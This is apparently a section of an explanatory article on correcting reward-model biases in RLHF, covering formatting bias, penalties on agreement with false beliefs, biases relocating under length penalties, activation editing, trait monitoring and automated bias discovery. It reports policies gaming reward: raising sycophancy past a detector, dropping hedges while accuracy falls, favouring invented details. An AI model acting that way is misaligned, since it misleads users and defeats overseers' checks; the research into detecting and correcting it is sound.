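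| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Affected pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two scores | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Rare traits needed special treatment. Fewer than 2 percent of answers contained bold text, so many training batches had none and the correlation became unstable. In one run that corrected only for bold text, accuracy on ordinary chat fell to 84.2 percent. When the researchers put the pairs with bold text in the same batches and left the extra term out of the others, accuracy returned to 98.0 percent.

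This is good evidence that a developer can remove a known formatting bias from a reward model with little downside. The evidence about policies is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues used the corrected model to re-rank existing chat models instead of training a new one over several rounds. If careful answers really do contain more lists, the method must also undervalue some of them, because it makes the quality score uncorrelated with lists.

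### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues set a more modest goal, which is to stop training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. They consider all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy does, and look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that exactly one policy fits this description. A developer would obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief. The penalty is

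λ = β ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. If agreement simply earns a bonus of 0.2, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.2/β) and the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the bonus exactly.

The formula matters more when a few agreeing answers have very high rewards. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.2, while 99 percent of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 1 percent have a reward of 1. With β at 0.1, the formula gives a penalty of 0.34, even though agreeing answers have a lower average reward.

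The exact penalty differs from prompt to prompt, and calculating it for each one would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It holds average agreement at its starting level but lets agreement rise on some prompts if it falls on others. If the reference policy already agrees too often, neither version reduces that agreement.

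Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement, and the developer must also know which beliefs are false. A model can agree without saying so, for example by mentioning only the facts on the user's side. Suppose 10 percent of the reference policy's answers agree with a mistake, and rater bias gives each of these a bonus of 0.2. The detector recognises four fifths of them, and the penalty exactly cancels the bonus on those. With β at 0.1, agreement still rises to 20 percent in one round, and the detector now misses most of it. If this policy becomes the next reference and the detector stays the same, agreement reaches 57 percent after the second round.

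Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has measured whether the smallest penalty keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

### Corrections that move the bias

A developer who penalises one trait may make another more common. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Hedges add tokens, and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so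 a policy penalised for length can increase its reward by dropping them.

Length may also be linked to agreement. The same paper analysed 14,375 answers from eight chat models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour them. But the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

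Zhang and colleagues found a similar side effect in a published reward model whose developers had fine-tuned it to remove several biases other than formatting. Its win rate for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, while its win rate for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent.

A newer group of methods edits the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. Fein and colleagues average the activations for long correct answers, do the same for short ones, and take the difference as a direction p that represents length. Scaling p to length 1, they then change each activation h to

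h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that points in that direction. This needs few labelled examples and no retraining. In the oldest reward model they tested, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The average accuracy of the five models on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

They also used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers, which is closer to how a reward model affects a policy. Average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and length-adjusted win rates on general prompts improved for four of the five models. The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging but failed for agreement with the user.

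Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppress individual neurons whose activity correlates with a chosen trait. They changed fewer than 2 percent of the neurons in reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Policies trained on preferences from these models did about as well on two chat benchmarks as policies trained with a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a step that measures which traits most influence the scores on a new data set and corrects those first. Both methods start from a list of traits.

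Standard tests can't show whether such a correction has removed a bias or moved it. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a successful correction, a relocated bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. This is because the trained policy may write answers unlike any in that set. The paper surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a relocated bias. It recommends running best-of-n or a short round of training with the corrected reward, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. Without this check, a relocated bias can carry over into the next round.

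### Counting traits from round to round

The simplest way to monitor a policy is to give every version the same kinds of prompts and count how often each trait appears. How many answers this takes depends on the size of the change. Suppose a developer wants to notice a rise in lists from 10 to 14 percent, which is what one round with a 51:49 preference and β at 0.1 would produce. The usual formula for comparing two shares gives the number of answers needed from each version:

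n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With only 100 answers from each version, the developer would detect it about one time in seven.

The answers must be independent, ideally one per prompt. Several answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the required number is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same correction to raters who work under shared conditions. With five answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the developer needs about 3,100 answers from each version.

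Tracking more traits also takes more answers. With a dozen unrelated traits and a 5 percent false alarm rate for each, almost half of all new versions would trigger at least one false alarm. Reducing this to 5 percent overall takes a stricter threshold, which raises the number of answers needed to about 1,800. The developer should also compare each version with the first one, since a slow drift may never produce a noticeable change from one version to the next.

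Counting traits in the policy's outputs takes little work because training has already magnified the effect of the raters' bias. Measuring a 51:49 preference directly takes about 10,000 matched pairs, but those pairs are still useful for finding the cause. If lists become more common while raters still prefer them 51% of the time, the growth probably comes from a moving reference policy or inherited data. If raters also prefer lists more often than before, the raters have changed. If raters are neutral but the reward model consistently scores lists higher, the reward model has an error that new comparisons may correct.

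A developer who finds a rising trait can filter the model-written examples before the next SFT stage, as OpenAI did with its creature words. Filtering can discard much of the data. If 45 percent of the last policy's answers contain lists, the developer must discard 86 percent of those answers, or 39 percent of all the examples, to bring the share back to 10 percent. When the developer has sampled many answers to each prompt, choosing the best one without a list avoids most of this loss. Filtering keeps the trait from accumulating across rounds, but it can still grow within each round. The next round can raise the share of lists from 10 to 45 percent again, rather than from 45 to 86 percent.

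### Traits that nobody has named

Developers have to find a particular bias before they can correct it, and none of these measures would have detected the goblin mentions before someone thought to count them. A fixed reference policy and a steady supply of reference data can limit a bias that no one has identified, but they hold back every trait, wanted or not.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to search for these biases. The model reads sampled answers with their rewards and suggests traits that might explain the high scores. Another model then rewrites answers to add or remove each trait. The search keeps traits that the reward model favours but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours, then tries variations on them.

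The researchers applied this to a leading open reward model on 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten held up on new prompts. One was a preference for triple spaces between words, which the search found through an answer that happened to contain a typing error. The reward model also favoured false details about events that never happened, although the judge chose the versions with such details only 16 percent of the time.

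The search can miss two kinds of bias. When researchers planted biases in a reward model, the search found them most reliably if many of the sampled answers had the trait and many lacked it. It would almost certainly miss a word that appears in one answer in 10,000. The search also counts a trait as a bias only if the judge rates it as undesirable. If the judge and the reward model both favor flattery, the search will never list it.

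Researchers can also search the ratings themselves for biases. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained a small network to describe how the two answers in a pair differ, using a few of 32 features for each pair. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated its effect on raters' choices, holding length constant. Across the data sets, these features achieved 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, so a good part of what drives the choices remains undescribed. *UNMASK* (2026) rediscovered length and formatting patterns in a reward model benchmark without instructions to look for them. It found nothing in one part of the benchmark, which could mean either that this part had no such patterns or that it had one outside the method's vocabulary.

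A single procedure can also both find a trait and correct for it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds each suspected trait to the worse answer in a pair and trains the reward model to keep scoring the better answer higher. But if the added trait appears only in losing answers, the model might learn to penalize it, much as earlier reward models learned to penalize length.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove a bias without naming it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how text arises, a model can recover the qualities raters are meant to reward without any measure of the unwanted traits. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that preference data cannot establish the assumptions needed to separate those qualities from the unwanted traits. A method of this kind may therefore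 work well in tests without giving a developer grounds to trust it on a new data set.

### Preferences worth keeping

Even with a complete list of traits, developers would still not know which ones to remove. In Movva and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points at equal length. Some of that may reflect a taste for decoration, but formatting can also make an answer easier to use. The reward model that Wang and colleagues studied favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, as a sensible reader might. Making it neutral about lists everywhere would make the guides worse.

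Raters also want incompatible things. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate in Chatbot Arena by 31 points, but the crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' data tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues relabelled the Arena votes that reflected a harmful preference against refusals, which improved a safety score by 37 percent without reducing general performance. Relabelling also overrode users' choices, which is easy to defend for toxic content but harder for matters of taste.

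For matters of taste, a developer can weight the features of a response differently for each user. In the Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues needed only a few choices from each annotator to better predict that person's other choices. The method can adjust only selected features, so someone who dislikes bullet points could get paragraphs without also getting more agreement with their politics.
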